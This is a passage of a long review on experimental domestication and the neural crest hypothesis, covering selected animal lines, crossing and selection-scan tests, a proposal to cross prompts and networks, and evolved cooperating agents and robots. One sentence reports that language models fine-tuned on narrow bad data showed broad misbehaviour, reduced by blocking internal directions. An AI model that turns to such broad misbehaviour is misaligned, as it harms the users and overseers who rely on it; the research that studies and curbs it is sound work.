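Two chemical messengers, serotonin and oxytocin, each changed in opposite directions in different species. The tame rats in Leipzig had less serotonin in their brains than the aggressive rats, while tame foxes had more than unselected foxes. Shikhevich, Kozhemyakina and colleagues (2025), in *Endogenous oxytocin and intermale interactions after oxytocin administrations in Norway rats*, found that tame rats had less oxytocin, a hormone involved in social behaviour, in their blood than aggressive rats. Biswa and colleagues found more oxytocin in mice bred to approach people than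 in their controls.

These conflicts may be smaller than they look, because the comparison groups differ. If aggressive rats have unusually high oxytocin, tame rats could have less than they do and still have more than unselected rats. The level in the blood can also be a poor guide to the brain. Shikhevich and colleagues counted more oxytocin-producing cells in one part of the tame rats' brains, despite the lower level in their blood. When the team gave rats oxytocin through the nose, aggressive males spent less time fighting, but tame males kicked their opponents more.

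The results for blood sugar are more consistent. Tame rats had lower blood sugar than aggressive ones, and *Effect of selection for behavior on the blood glucose level in foxes* reports that tame foxes had lower blood sugar than unselected or aggressive ones. Stress hormones raise blood sugar, so a calmer reaction to the person taking the sample could explain both results.

The lines may also respond differently to stress early in life. Gulevich, Shikhevich and colleagues (2015), in *The influence of social environment in early life on the behavior*, weaned young male rats early and changed their cagemates every day for a week. In unselected males, this treatment reduced testosterone and the relative weight of the testes. They report other effects in the selected lines. Treated tame rats had less corticosterone at rest, and treated aggressive rats had less after stress, than untreated rats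 of the same line. Selection in opposite directions thus seems to have changed the response in both lines, so tameness itself is an unlikely cause. Longer adaptation to captivity could be the cause instead.

### Growth and brain size in junglefowl

The clearest physical change in the junglefowl was in body weight. The birds chosen as parents of the different lines did not differ in growth. Five generations later, low-fear birds grew largest, high-fear birds smallest, and unselected birds were in between. *Tameness correlates with domestication related traits in a Red Junglefowl intercross* reports that less fearful birds were also bigger and grew faster after the lines were crossed. Genetic drift between two separate lines could not easily produce that pattern.

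Comparison with an unselected line shows which selected line has changed. Chicks of low-fear parents averaged 26.4 grams, chicks of unselected parents 26.3, and chicks of high-fear parents 22.9. The low-fear line had therefore hardly changed, while selection for high fear, or drift in the high-fear line, had made the chicks smaller. Bélteky and colleagues instead describe the gap of about 15% between the selected lines as low-fear birds having larger offspring.

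Brain size is harder to interpret because it depends on body size. Agnvall, Bélteky and Jensen (2017), in *Brain size is reduced by selection for tameness in Red Junglefowl*, weighed the brains of adult birds after five generations. High-fear birds had heavier brains, in absolute terms and after correction for body weight. In the tenth generation, Katajamaa and Jensen weighed the brains of 18 five-week-old chicks from each line, and this time the low-fear line had heavier brains in absolute terms.

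The brains of the low-fear birds still made up a smaller share of body weight, as in domestic chickens. But bigger birds normally have smaller brains relative to their bodies. If brain weight rises with the square root of body weight, a bird that weighs 21% more will have a brain only 10% heavier. The brain's share of body weight will then be 9% smaller, even if selection has not changed the brain itself. When Katajamaa and Jensen included body weight in their statistical model, the difference in brain size disappeared (p = 0.92).

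Selection may still have affected brain size, because the lines differed so much in body weight that a sample of 36 chicks could not easily separate the effect of line from that of body size. Agnvall and colleagues' adult birds may also differ from chicks because some changes appear only late in growth. *Selection for Reduced Fear of Humans Changes Brain and Cerebellum Size* reports that selection affected the size of the brain and cerebellum, and the number of nerve cells in the cerebellum, a region that helps coordinate movement. It is safest to conclude only that brains changed somehow, not that tameness makes them smaller.

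The same difficulty applies to other organs. Agnvall and colleagues found that high-fear birds had smaller bodies, and that their hearts, livers, spleens and testes were heavier relative to body size. In rats, however, the tame line had the larger spleens.

### Faces, coats and gene activity

In *Facial shape differences between rats selected for tame and aggressive behaviors*, Singh, Albert and colleagues (2017) placed 48 landmarks on scans of 33 tame and 22 aggressive rat skulls. The tame rats had slightly wider, flatter faces and shorter snouts, even after correction for size. Their coat colour also varied in ways that the aggressive rats' did not.

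The tame rats did not show the reduced size difference between males and females that is often seen in domestic animals. Tame males had the largest skulls in the sample, whereas early reports described tame male foxes as having smaller, more female-like skulls. Singh and colleagues suggest that the change in face shape might be a side effect of selection for tameness, but they had no unselected rats for comparison, so aggressive rats could have developed longer snouts while tame rats stayed as they were.

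Wild house mice that lived near people developed more white patches over a few generations, and their young had shorter heads and smaller bodies. *A longitudinal study of phenotypic changes in early domestication of house mice* suggests that regular capture and handling drove away the mice that feared people most. But nobody measured tameness or selected for it, and the researchers accept that other processes could explain the changes. White patches did not spread in the mice bred to approach a hand.

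Gene activity in the brain gives little support for a single shared mechanism. *A Comparison of Brain Gene Expression Levels in Domesticated and Wild Animals* reports 28 genes whose activity differed between tame and aggressive rats, at a threshold where about one in ten such findings is expected to be false. Only one of these also differed between wild and domestic rabbits. A wider comparison with 209 genes from dogs, pigs and rabbits narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), so some overlap remains possible.

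In junglefowl, Bélteky and colleagues found 21 genes that differed between the high-fear and low-fear lines in the hypothalamus and thalamus, which help control stress responses. Most had known roles in sperm function or immunity, and few had known roles in behaviour. Comparisons with the unselected line showed only four differences, but the sample included just four unselected birds.

A gene can also differ in activity between tame and aggressive rats without contributing to tameness. Heyne and colleagues found that *Slc17a7*, which helps nerve cells package a chemical signal, was twice as active in the tame rats' brains. But when they crossed the two lines, DNA near the gene increased its activity if it came from aggressive ancestors. Something elsewhere in the genome, or in the rats' lives, must have outweighed that effect in the original lines.

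### Docility in cattle

Cattle breeders usually estimate side effects from the records and pedigrees of working herds instead of breeding separate lines. Their genetic correlations are therefore predictions of what selection would change, rather than observed changes. They measure docility by scoring an animal's behaviour in a crush (a narrow stall that holds it still) or by measuring how fast it leaves. Because a fast exit indicates low docility, a trait that correlates negatively with exit speed correlates positively with docility.

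Most estimated correlations between docility and growth are small. Those that differ from zero tend to favour docile animals, at roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Correlations with meat quality can be stronger. In tropical beef breeds in Australia, genetic correlations between calm temperament and tender meat are about 0.3 to 0.4. Fear may explain part of this link, since an animal that panics before slaughter uses up energy stored in its muscles, which affects the meat. Correlations with milk yield are generally weak and differ in sign between studies.

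Farmers have reason to worry that selecting for docility will weaken maternal defence, a cow's readiness to protect her calf. A cow that tolerates people might also tolerate predators, but there are too few precise estimates to tell. If docility and maternal defence were equally heritable and had a genetic correlation of −0.2, raising docility by one standard deviation would reduce defence by 0.2 standard deviations. To distinguish that correlation from zero, a breeder would need a standard error of about 0.1 or less. It would also help to record defence against dogs or other predators separately from aggression towards the farmer, because selection for docility is meant to reduce only the aggression towards the farmer.

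### Do the linked traits still go together in dogs?

If tameness shares causes with other traits, those traits should still vary together among dogs. In *Behavioural correlations of the domestication syndrome are decoupled in modern dog breeds*, Hansen Wheat, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2019) examined behaviour in 76,158 dogs of 78 breeds. Sociability was correlated with playfulness, and fearfulness with aggression, in the expected direction, but both correlations were stronger in ancient breeds than in modern ones.

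Hansen Wheat and colleagues conclude that the links between these behaviours have weakened during the history of dogs. Recent breeding for particular jobs and looks could have weakened them by favouring new combinations, such as a playful dog that is wary of strangers. The result shows that the links are not fixed, though they may still have had a genetic basis. A comparison of living breeds can't show whether the links were strong in the first dogs, because ancient breeds have also continued to evolve.

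Physical appearance is even less closely related to tameness. *The taming of the neural crest* finds that across breeds, the physical features of the domestication syndrome do not vary with the degree of tameness. Short-faced breeds may be less afraid of strangers, but breeders shortened their faces long after domestication. Among English cocker spaniels, solid-coloured dogs are more likely than patched ones to be aggressive towards people, though the colour probably does not cause the aggression.

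Platzer, Gunter and Feuerbacher (2023), in *Exploring the Domestication Syndrome Hypothesis in Dogs*, tested whether dogs with more white in their coats have less of the stress hormone cortisol, as they should if a change in the neural crest produces both white patches and a weaker stress response. They used photographs to classify 208 dogs from five American shelters by coat pattern, pigment and white spotting, and measured cortisol in the dogs' urine. None of the three coat traits predicted cortisol, either in the shelter or on outings with people.

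Only 17 of the dogs were mostly white, so the study could have missed a small effect. The dogs also came from mixed backgrounds, and breeders have selected directly for coat colour through many genes. A white patch caused by a pigment gene gives no information about the neural crest's effect on stress. The study is therefore better evidence against judging a shelter dog's temperament by its coat than against a link between the two in the earliest domestic animals.

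### Which changes recur

The table compares the selected lines, including the foxes and the mice bred to approach a hand. "Not measured" means none of the studies described here compared the lines on that trait. The table compares tame rats with aggressive rats, and low-fear junglefowl mostly with high-fear birds. It omits cattle and dogs because the evidence on them comes from correlations.

| Trait | Foxes | Rats | Junglefowl | Mice bred to approach | Mice slow to attack |
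|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fear or anxiety in other situations | Not measured | Changed: lower | Conflicting | Unchanged | Changed: more freezing |
| Aggression or dominance towards own species | Not measured | Changed: less fighting | Changed: more dominant | Unchanged | Selected trait |
| Stress hormones | Changed: lower | Conflicting: lower at first, then similar under stress | Not measured | Not measured | Changed: stronger response |
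| Brain serotonin | Changed: higher | Changed: lower | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Blood oxytocin | Not measured | Changed: lower | Not measured | Changed: higher | Not measured |
| Blood sugar | Changed: lower | Changed: lower | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
| Body weight | Not measured | Not measured | Changed: heavier | Not measured | Not measured |
| Brain size | Conflicting | Not measured | Conflicting | Not measured | Not measured |
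| Face or skull shape | Conflicting | Changed: shorter snout | Not measured | Unchanged | Not measured |
| Coat colour or white patches | Changed: more patches | Changed: more varied | Not measured | Unchanged | Not measured |

Researchers have not shown that any unselected trait changed in the same direction in all five experiments. The evidence for a recurring change is strongest for reduced stress hormones, but the difference faded in rats and was reversed in the Groningen mice. Lower blood sugar and more varied coats appeared in both foxes and rats. However, the fox and rat lines come from the same institute, and with one pair of lines in each species, chance alone would make a trait change in the same direction in both about half the time. Serotonin and oxytocin changed in opposite directions, and larger bodies have so far been found only in junglefowl.

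The many gaps in the evidence matter as much as the conflicting results. *A Principal Components Analysis and Functional Annotation of Differentially Expressed Genes*, a 2024 study of the Novosibirsk rats, still calls the evidence from experimental domestication fragmentary. Measuring the same ten traits in all five experiments, each with its own unselected line, would be far more informative than measuring new traits in one of them.

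## Finding the cause of an unselected change

When the same trait changes in several tame populations, the cause may differ among them. Biologists have three main explanations for the domestication syndrome. Tameness and the other traits may depend on the same embryonic cells, captivity may have similar effects across species on which animals reproduce, or the traits may have separate causes. Comparing lines rarely shows which explanation is correct, because a tame line could differ from its wild relatives under any of them. Crossing two lines is a better test, because it shows whether the traits can be inherited separately.

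### Too few neural crest cells

The neural crest is a group of stem cells along the upper edge of the neural tube, the embryonic structure that becomes the brain and spinal cord. These cells migrate through the embryo and turn into pigment cells, much of the skull, the cells that build teeth, and the inner part of the adrenal glands, among other tissues. Wilkins, Wrangham and Fitch (2014), in *The “Domestication Syndrome” in Mammals*, propose that selection for tameness leaves animals with slightly too few of them. Their argument has four steps:

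1. People breed from the animals that show the least fear and aggression.
2. Some of these animals are calm because their adrenal glands and sympathetic nervous system, which together produce the fight-or-flight response, are less active or mature late.
3. Both depend on neural crest cells, so breeding from calm animals spreads gene variants that reduce the supply of these cells.
4. The same variants reduce the supply to the skin, face, teeth and ears, which then change although nobody selected them.

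An embryo can have too few neural crest cells because fewer form, they migrate poorly or they divide too little on arrival. Wilkins and colleagues suspect that poor migration matters most. White patches tend to appear on the paws, the tip of the tail and the middle of the belly, the places furthest from where the cells start.

Fur without pigment cells is white. Fewer cells in the face make a smaller jaw, fewer tooth-building cells make smaller teeth, and an ear with too little cartilage flops over. The brain does not develop from the neural crest, but crest cells release a signal that keeps forebrain cells alive. When researchers removed crest cells from chick embryos, large parts of the forebrain failed to develop. Wilkins and colleagues concede that they cannot directly explain curly tails.

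Slow development could make an animal tame, and so could a weak stress hormone response. Unselected fox kits become fearful of strange animals at about six weeks, when their stress system matures. In the tame line this happens at three to four months, so the kits have much longer to get used to people. Dogs have between four and ten months, but a dog that meets no people in that time stays fearful for life. On this account, selection partly changed what a young fox has time to learn.

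Human disorders show that a fault in neural crest cells can affect several organs at once. In Treacher Collins syndrome, a shortage of one protein reduces the number of crest cells that build the face, and patients have small jaws, abnormal teeth and malformed ears. Mowat–Wilson syndrome narrows the jaw and alters the ears, and its discoverers described patients as having a happy demeanour, which Wilkins and colleagues compare to tameness. But the syndrome also causes intellectual disability and epilepsy, so the demeanour may be unrelated to the adrenal glands.

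No known mutation reproduces the whole domestication syndrome. Wilkins and colleagues therefore expect dozens of genes to contribute, each with a small effect that depends on the others. For example, in one inbred mouse strain, a single copy of a faulty *Pax3* gene causes little more than a white patch on the belly. When researchers crossed this strain with another mouse species and bred the hybrids back to the inbred strain, the same mutation produced patches of many kinds and, in some mice, a shorter snout. Such dependence between genes could explain why each domestic species has only some of the traits, but it also means that no single missing trait can refute the hypothesis.

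The link between the adrenal glands and tameness looks like the weakest part of the causal chain. The Novosibirsk rat lines still differed in behaviour after their stress hormone levels had become similar, and the less aggressive Groningen mice had the stronger hormonal response. In addition, cortisol and corticosterone come from the outer layer of the adrenal gland, which neural crest cells influence but do not form. A longer period for getting used to people might still keep the rats tame, but then their adult hormone levels would be weak evidence of the cause.

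### Four changes in who reproduces

Gleeson and Wilson agree that many of the traits develop from the neural crest, but consider this a coincidence. Horns, large teeth, bright colours, voices and the glands that control breeding all develop at least partly from crest cells. Any major change in selection on reproduction will therefore affect crest-derived traits, whether or not the traits share genes. They argue that captivity causes four such changes, two mainly in males and two in females:

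- Fights between males decide less. Keepers cull dangerous males and control mating, so horns, large canines and aggression no longer bring a male more offspring.
- Females have less choice. A female can mate only with the males that the keeper provides, so a male gains less from the colours or calls that would attract her in the wild.
- Food is reliable and predators are absent. A female that breeds early, often or out of season is less likely to lose her young, so selection no longer favours a strict breeding season.
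- Mothers are under more stress, at least in the first generations. Stressed females have fewer and lighter young, and more of the young die, so females that stay calm in captivity leave more descendants.

This hypothesis explains why the syndrome differs between species and sexes. Horns should shrink in species whose males fight with them, and coats should change most where males use colour to compete for mates. A general shortage of neural crest cells would not obviously produce that pattern.

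Their main evidence is King and Donaldson's wild-caught rats, which became calm although nobody selected them for it. In the early generations, the rats ran wildly about their cages and gnawed the wire. Most of the wild mothers seemed unable to nurse their pups, and the experimenters gave some litters to tame albino foster mothers. Later females had more litters, heavier pups and longer reproductive lives, and eventually reproduced more than rats in the wild. New coat colours also appeared, along with a mutation that shortened the tail by removing vertebrae.

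These rats show that some of the syndrome can appear without deliberate selection for tameness. Tameness may still have mattered, because cages favoured calm mothers, and these may have been the tame ones. *The domestication of the larynx* makes the similar point that altered reproduction and selection for tameness can occur together and that one may cause the other.

Inbreeding could also explain the coats. Only six wild females bred. Suppose they mated with six males, and one of the 12 founders carried one copy of a recessive variant that makes fur white only in rats with two copies. The variant's frequency would be 1/24, and with random mating about 0.17% of the rats would be white. If the rats then became as inbred as the offspring of full siblings, about 1.2% would be white, almost seven times as many, without any selection. King and Donaldson had no second caged line from the same founders,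 so they could not check how often such coats appear by chance.

### Separate causes for separate traits

Johnsson and colleagues argue that several of these traits need no common explanation. They accept that nearly all domestic animals have changed in behaviour, colour, and the size and composition of the body and brain, but they don't count floppy ears, short faces or curly tails among these common changes. Even the accepted changes vary between species. The brain has shrunk by 7% relative to body size in domestic pigeons and by 35% in turkeys, and skulls have changed in many species, but not all in the same way.

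The remaining similarities could have several causes. Farmers may have selected for more than one trait in each species. Separate genes for tameness and colour may lie close together, which could make the two traits change together. This could happen in several related species, because they often keep their genes in a similar order. A change in the brain's control of hormones could alter both fear and the breeding season without involving the neural crest.

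The most important distinction Johnsson and colleagues make is between a gene with several functions and a gene variant with several effects. Many neural crest genes help to build several tissues. But if a mutation alters DNA that controls one of these genes only in the skin, it will change the coat without affecting the adrenal glands, so breeding for tameness will not spread it. The neural crest hypothesis requires variants that affect both tameness and other traits, and they find little direct evidence that domestic animals have such variants.

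Dog breeds show that breeders can separate tameness from the physical traits that often accompany it. The canton of Zurich bans the Staffordshire bull terrier as potentially dangerous, yet *The taming of the neural crest* points out that the breed has a short snout, folded ears and often white fur. However, a legal ban is a crude measure of aggression, and some working dogs fit the expected pattern. Dogs bred to guard livestock tend to stay playful like puppies and have short heads and floppy ears, while herding dogs keep parts of the hunting sequence and often have long heads and erect ears. Breeders may have created or broken these associations long after the first dogs became tame.

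### Findings that would refute the neural crest hypothesis

Wilkins and colleagues replied to Johnsson and colleagues in 2021. They said that the critics had misrepresented parts of the hypothesis, and pointed to studies that had found signs of selection on neural crest genes in domestic animals. According to Gleeson and Wilson, they also named three findings that would refute it:

- removing neural crest cells from embryos does not change the traits that depend on them;
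- domestic animals do not have significantly fewer neural crest cells than their wild counterparts;
- domestic animals have no mutations in neural crest genes.

Comparing cell numbers is the only strong test. Embryologists already know that removing crest cells damages the face and brain, so repeating that experiment would add nothing to what we know about domestication. Looking for mutations in crest genes is also a weak test, because so many genes are involved that almost any two populations will differ in some of them. Counting the cells is difficult because they exist as a separate group only in early embryos. *Hominin Population Structure, Mating Systems, and Intrasexual Competition* (2025) cites earlier work on how hard it is to test the hypothesis directly in mammals.

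Wilkins and colleagues proposed stronger experiments in 2014. Researchers could label crest cells from domestic chickens, transplant them into junglefowl embryos and see whether the transplanted cells are less active than the host's own. They could also engineer wild mice or rats to have slightly fewer crest cells. If the engineered animals had white patches and short jaws but were as fearful as other wild animals, the hypothesis would no longer explain why selecting tame animals changes coats and jaws.

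Other researchers have looked for effects in adult anatomy by comparing tissues that develop from the neural crest with neighbouring tissues that do not. *Modularity patterns in mammalian domestication* (2021) divides the skull this way and predicts that, if the hypothesis is right, the crest-derived bones will be more varied and less tightly coordinated with each other in domestic animals than in wild ones. Gleeson and Wilson describe the anatomical evidence so far as equivocal.

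*The domestication of the larynx* (2024) proposes a similar comparison in the larynx. The thyroid cartilage, at the front, develops almost entirely from crest cells, while the cricoid cartilage below it does not. The paper predicts that crest-derived parts should differ between tame and unselected foxes, and argues that no rival hypothesis predicts this. But Gleeson and Wilson list the larynx among the features that males use in competition, so they could also expect it to change in species whose males compete by calling. Because an excess of crest cells can also shrink the larynx, the paper predicts a change in size or shape but not its direction. The most useful result would be to find that the thyroid cartilage, but not the cricoid, had changed in tame foxes of both sexes and that neither had changed in unselected foxes.

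### Crossing two lines

The standard way to test whether traits share inherited causes is to cross two lines and study the grandchildren. Suppose all the rats in one line are tame and white-spotted, and all those in another are aggressive and plain. Their offspring inherit one set of chromosomes from each line. Breeding these offspring with each other reshuffles the chromosomes, so the grandchildren can inherit one trait without the other.

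Spotted grandchildren will be tamer than plain ones if the same gene variant causes both traits, but equally tame on average if the responsible genes are on different chromosomes. The cross also reveals associations due to drift, because it usually separates genes that spread together in one line by chance.

Genes that are close neighbours need more generations to separate. If c is the recombination fraction and the animals mate at random, the correlation between two such genes t generations after the grandchildren is

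(1 − 2c) × (1 − c)^t

| Chance of separation per generation (c) | Correlation in the grandchildren | Correlation six generations later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (one gene affects both traits) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.92 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.43 |
| 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.16 |
| 0.50 (different chromosomes) | 0 | 0 |

A lack of correlation in the grandchildren is more informative than a correlation. When many genes affect each trait, some genes for one trait will lie near genes for the other by chance. If 30 genes affect tameness and 30 affect jaw length, and they are scattered over a rat's 21 pairs of chromosomes, each tameness gene will on average share its chromosome with one or two jaw genes. Tameness and jaw length could then be correlated in the grandchildren even if no gene affected both.

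Researchers can also find roughly where the genes lie. They test each grandchild for markers, places where the two lines' DNA differs, and look for markers whose inheritance predicts a trait. A stretch of chromosome found this way is called a quantitative trait locus, or QTL.

For *Genetic architecture of tameness in a rat model of animal domestication* (2009), Albert, Carlborg and colleagues crossed the tame and aggressive Novosibirsk rats. They measured 45 traits in more than 700 rats and tested 201 markers. They found two QTLs for tameness, both of which overlapped QTLs for anxiety and adrenal gland weight. Another QTL affected white spots but had no significant effect on tameness.

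The results support the first half of the neural crest chain better than the second. Tameness and adrenal weight may share genes, but a QTL covers many genes, so the overlap could be due to linkage. White spotting, the trait most clearly connected to the neural crest, was inherited separately. So in these rats, selection for tameness probably did not spread the spotting variant through a shared gene, and drift is a more likely cause.

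Wilkins and colleagues could answer that they expect dozens of genes with small effects. A scan of 700 animals will usually miss a gene that accounts for less than about 2% of the variation in a trait. But if many such genes affected both spots and tameness, their effects would add up, and spotted grandchildren would be tamer on average even if the scan detected no single gene. If a quarter of 700 rats had spots, comparing the average tameness of spotted and plain rats would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of a quarter of a standard deviation. The scan is therefore weak evidence against small shared effects, and this comparison would be a better test of them.

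Crosses in chickens have given mixed results. In the cross between wild junglefowl and domestic birds described by Johnsson and colleagues, more recombination separated the traits. In the cross between the Linköping lines, less fearful birds still grew faster, possibly because of a shared gene or close linkage. Fear itself might also slow growth, for example by keeping nervous birds away from the feeder when people are around. Rearing the second generation of the cross out of sight of people would test this, because the difference in growth should shrink if fear is slowing growth.

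A cross is harder to interpret if a trait is not inherited in the ordinary way. Belyaev proposed that a gene for the white star on a fox's forehead switches on and off between generations. The star appeared or disappeared about once in 100 inheritances, while ordinary mutations change a given gene about once in a million. Wilkins and colleagues suggest that such changes may alter how active a gene is without altering its DNA sequence. In a cross, a star that comes and goes would look less closely tied to tameness than it is.

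### Signs of selection near neural crest genes

Researchers can also search the DNA of domestic animals for signs of past selection. Rubio and Summers (2022), in *Neural crest cell genes and the domestication syndrome*, compared 15 domestic or supposedly self-domesticated mammals with one wild relative each. They studied 11 neural crest genes listed in Wilkins and colleagues' paper and 11 control genes, which they found by searching a database for "metabolism".

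Some mutations in a gene change the protein it codes for, and others, called silent mutations, do not. If protein-changing mutations are unusually common at one position, selection may have favoured new versions of the protein. Rubio and Summers counted the positions where the ratio of protein-changing to silent mutations was significantly higher in the domestic lineages than in the wild ones. Their counts add up to 200 positions in the neural crest genes and 10 in the control genes. Ten of the 11 neural crest genes had at least one, compared with three of the 11 control genes.

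Rubio and Summers consider this test conservative. It covers only the parts of genes that code for proteins, but most signs of selection in domestic animals are in the DNA that controls when genes are active. The hypothesis also allows different crest genes to have changed in each species, which would make a shared pattern harder to find.

But the result has several possible explanations besides selection for tameness. The ratio also rises when selection becomes weaker, because slightly harmful mutations are then more likely to persist. Rubio and Summers tested for this and found weaker selection in one of the crest genes, *sox10*. Three genes contained 142 of the 200 positions, and the count is biased towards long genes, which have more positions to test.

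The wild relatives are also often distant. Rubio and Summers paired cats with leopards, guinea pigs with capybaras and cattle with bison. The ancestors of cats and leopards separated about ten million years ago, while people have kept cats for roughly ten thousand years, so almost all the mutations on the cat's branch happened in wild animals. This makes domestication a less likely reason that crest genes changed more than control genes, although the long wild history doesn't explain the difference either.

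Most importantly, the study did not measure any traits. Even if selection acted on a crest gene, the DNA sequence cannot show whether the favoured variant made animals tamer, changed their coats or helped them resist disease. Johnsson and colleagues make this objection to scans for selection in general. For example, supporters of the neural crest hypothesis cite signs of selection near the gene *SOX2* in rabbits. This gene also keeps precursor cells in the brain from turning into nerve cells too early, so a variant could affect behaviour without altering the neural crest. In chickens, ancient DNA shows that two strong cases of selection, at *TSHR* and *BCO2*, happened long after people first domesticated the birds. A cross is stronger evidence than a scan for selection because it can link a stretch of DNA to both traits in the same animals.

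### From comparison to intervention

These methods can be combined into a procedure with four steps, ordered from the easiest to the most informative.

The first step is to compare the selected line with a neutral control and, if possible, with wild or unaltered relatives. Captivity changes reproduction in both captive lines, so Gleeson and Wilson's hypothesis predicts changes that the two share. For example, the skulls of both farmed fox lines have less space for the brain than those of wild foxes. The hypothesis does not by itself explain a difference between the tame line and the control. Such a difference suggests selection for tameness or drift, which replicate lines can distinguish.

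If there is a gap, Lord and colleagues require that tamer individuals within the selected line also be more likely to have the trait. Comparing littermates tests this better than comparing individuals across the whole line. If one tame founder happened to have white patches, its descendants may be both tame and patched even though different genes cause the two traits. Littermates share ancestors, so a difference between them is less likely to reflect family history.

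The next step is to cross the selected line with the control and, if the traits still go together, to breed for several more generations. The control is a better choice for the cross than an aggressive line, which may have changed in its own way.

A final test is to directly change only the suspected cause. A cross can show that two traits share an inherited cause, but not whether one trait produces the other. If a calm temperament lengthens the breeding season, calming a fox by careful handling should lengthen its season too. If a gene affects both traits separately, handling will change only the fox's temperament. The equivalent experiment for the neural crest hypothesis is to slightly reduce the number of crest cells in a wild mouse.

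The last two steps could also be adapted to software agents. What follows is a proposal for populations bred by selection. Prompts are easier to cross than animals, because a developer can separate any two instructions, however close together they are. The developer would list the instructions that distinguish the selected prompt from a control prompt, write new prompts containing every combination of them, and score each one on both traits. Suppose selection for short answers has produced a prompt that tells a model to show no working and to answer in French. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

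| Instructions in the prompt | Words per answer | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 150 | 60% |
| Show no working | 20 | 35% |
| Answer in French | 155 | 59% |
| Both | 21 | 34% |

The instruction to show no working shortens the answers and lowers accuracy, so the two changes share a cause. The instruction to answer in French has almost no effect on length or accuracy, and probably spread only because it was in the same prompt. The developer could test what lowers accuracy by keeping the instruction to show no working but supplying the intermediate steps with each question. If accuracy recovers while the answers stay short, the missing steps caused the loss.

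Networks are harder to cross. If the selected network and the control descend from the same parent network, a developer could build hybrids that take each block of weights at random from one or the other, and check whether the two traits still vary together. Copying whole blocks would separate their effects, whereas averaging the weights would weaken all the effects at once. But blocks that changed together may not work apart, and a hybrid that fails at everything would lose both traits, which could make them falsely appear to share a cause. The developer should discard hybrids that fail unrelated tasks, and cross only networks that split within the last few generations.

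The developer could test the cause directly by restoring the suspected weights to their earlier values, or blocking the internal signal they produce, and checking whether the unselected trait reverts while the selected one remains. Researchers did something similar with language models fine-tuned on narrow bad data, and found that blocking a few internal directions during training greatly reduced broad misbehaviour. However, those models were produced by gradient training, not by selection within a population.

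## Testing digital organisms, robots and reinforcement-learning agents selected to cooperate

Foxes, rats, mice and junglefowl share neural crest cells, stress hormones and common ancestors, any of which could explain why the same traits change in each. Simulated agents and simple robots have none of these. When researchers evolved them in games where agents can benefit from cooperating, other traits still changed, including the size of their networks, the honesty of their signals and how evenly they shared. Simulations are easier to repeat than animal breeding, so many of these experiments have ten or more replicate populations. But most of the researchers selected for points, food or wins, and few selected for cooperativeness itself.

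### Larger networks in repeated games

McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, evolved small neural networks that played repeated games against each other. Each network took its own and its opponent's points from the previous round as input and produced a probability of cooperating in the next. Between input and output, it could have up to ten nodes for calculation and ten for memory. A network with none of these nodes either always cooperated or always defected.

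Each population had 50 networks, and every network played all the others. A network's fitness was its average points per round minus a penalty for its number of nodes. Networks reproduced in proportion to fitness, and mutations altered their connections and added or removed nodes. Ten populations played the prisoner's dilemma for 50,000 generations. Ten more played the snowdrift game, in which the best reply to a defector is to cooperate, so some cooperation survives even in single encounters.

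McNally and colleagues measured selection for larger networks as the covariance between fitness and number of nodes. Fitness already included the penalty, so a positive covariance means that the benefit of extra nodes exceeded the penalty. The covariance was highest while cooperation was rising from the level expected in single encounters, because a network with memory could then cooperate with cooperators and not with others.

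These results do not show that selecting for cooperation makes agents more intelligent, because selection acted on points rather than cooperation, and populations with larger networks did not cooperate more. The rank correlation between average network size and cooperation was −0.23 in the prisoner's dilemma and 0.009 in the snowdrift game. Cooperation was more extreme, either high or low, in populations with larger networks. Some networks used their memory to cooperate at first and then defect. A developer who kept only the networks that cooperated most often might even end up with the smallest ones, because an unconditional cooperator needs no nodes.

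A large network can also result from ancestry. In *Big Brains and Changing Environments*, Heesom-Green, Shock and Nitschke (2026) evolved networks that searched for food, where larger networks used more energy. In some populations, the colours that marked food and poison changed with the seasons from the start. Others began in a constant environment and switched to the changing one by generation 300. At generation 1,100, populations that had switched abruptly still had larger networks than those that had always faced changing seasons. When the changes were unpredictable, they also found more food. After 800 generations in the same conditions, these populations still differed because of their history, much as farmed foxes differ from wild ones because of what fur farmers did before 1959. Nobody selected for or measured cooperation in this experiment, but it shows that simulated lines also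 need common founders if they are to be compared.

### Losing abilities that are no longer needed

Cooperation in McNally and colleagues' populations rose and fell in cycles. Networks that responded to their opponents' behaviour made cooperation common. Unconditional cooperators then spread while retaliation was not needed. Once few networks could retaliate, defectors invaded.

An unused ability can disappear for two reasons, and experiments with digital organisms (self-copying programs) can distinguish them. In 2007 Ostrowski, Ofria and Lenski moved programs that could perform several computations into an environment that rewarded only one, and studied how they lost the others. One possible reason is pleiotropy, in which a mutation that improves the rewarded computation also breaks an unrewarded one, perhaps by overwriting an instruction that both need. The other is decay, in which mutations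 that break the unused ability spread by drift because they don't affect reproduction.

A computer can store every ancestor, so a researcher can find the mutation that broke the ability, insert it alone into the parent program and measure how fast the program reproduces. Faster reproduction suggests pleiotropy, and no change suggests decay. Decay can be quick. Suppose an ability depends on 20 instructions, each with a 0.25% chance of mutating each time the program is copied, and any mutation breaks it. About 5% of offspring then lose the ability each generation, and after 50 generations only about 8% of lineages still have it.

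A cooperative population could lose retaliation in two ways. In McNally and colleagues' model, each memory node lowered fitness, so a mutation that removed one could raise fitness directly. Mutations that only weakened a network's response to defection would not lower fitness while nobody defected. Retaliation could also be lost in this second way in other populations that rarely meet a defector, even without a penalty on network size.

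### Robots that help relatives and mislead strangers

Floreano and Keller (2010) report in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection* that robots can evolve cooperation, and even altruism, within a few hundred generations. A simple neural network controls each robot, and random mutations alter the network.

*Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology* describes an experiment with miniature robots that pushed tokens to a nest. A robot could push a small token alone, but large tokens required several robots. Each robot's fitness depended on how well it collected tokens. Groups of unrelated robots evolved to push the small tokens, which was best for each robot's own fitness. Groups of related robots evolved to push the large tokens together, even though this lowered their own fitness.

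The result fits Hamilton's rule, which predicts that altruism will spread if

rb − c > 0

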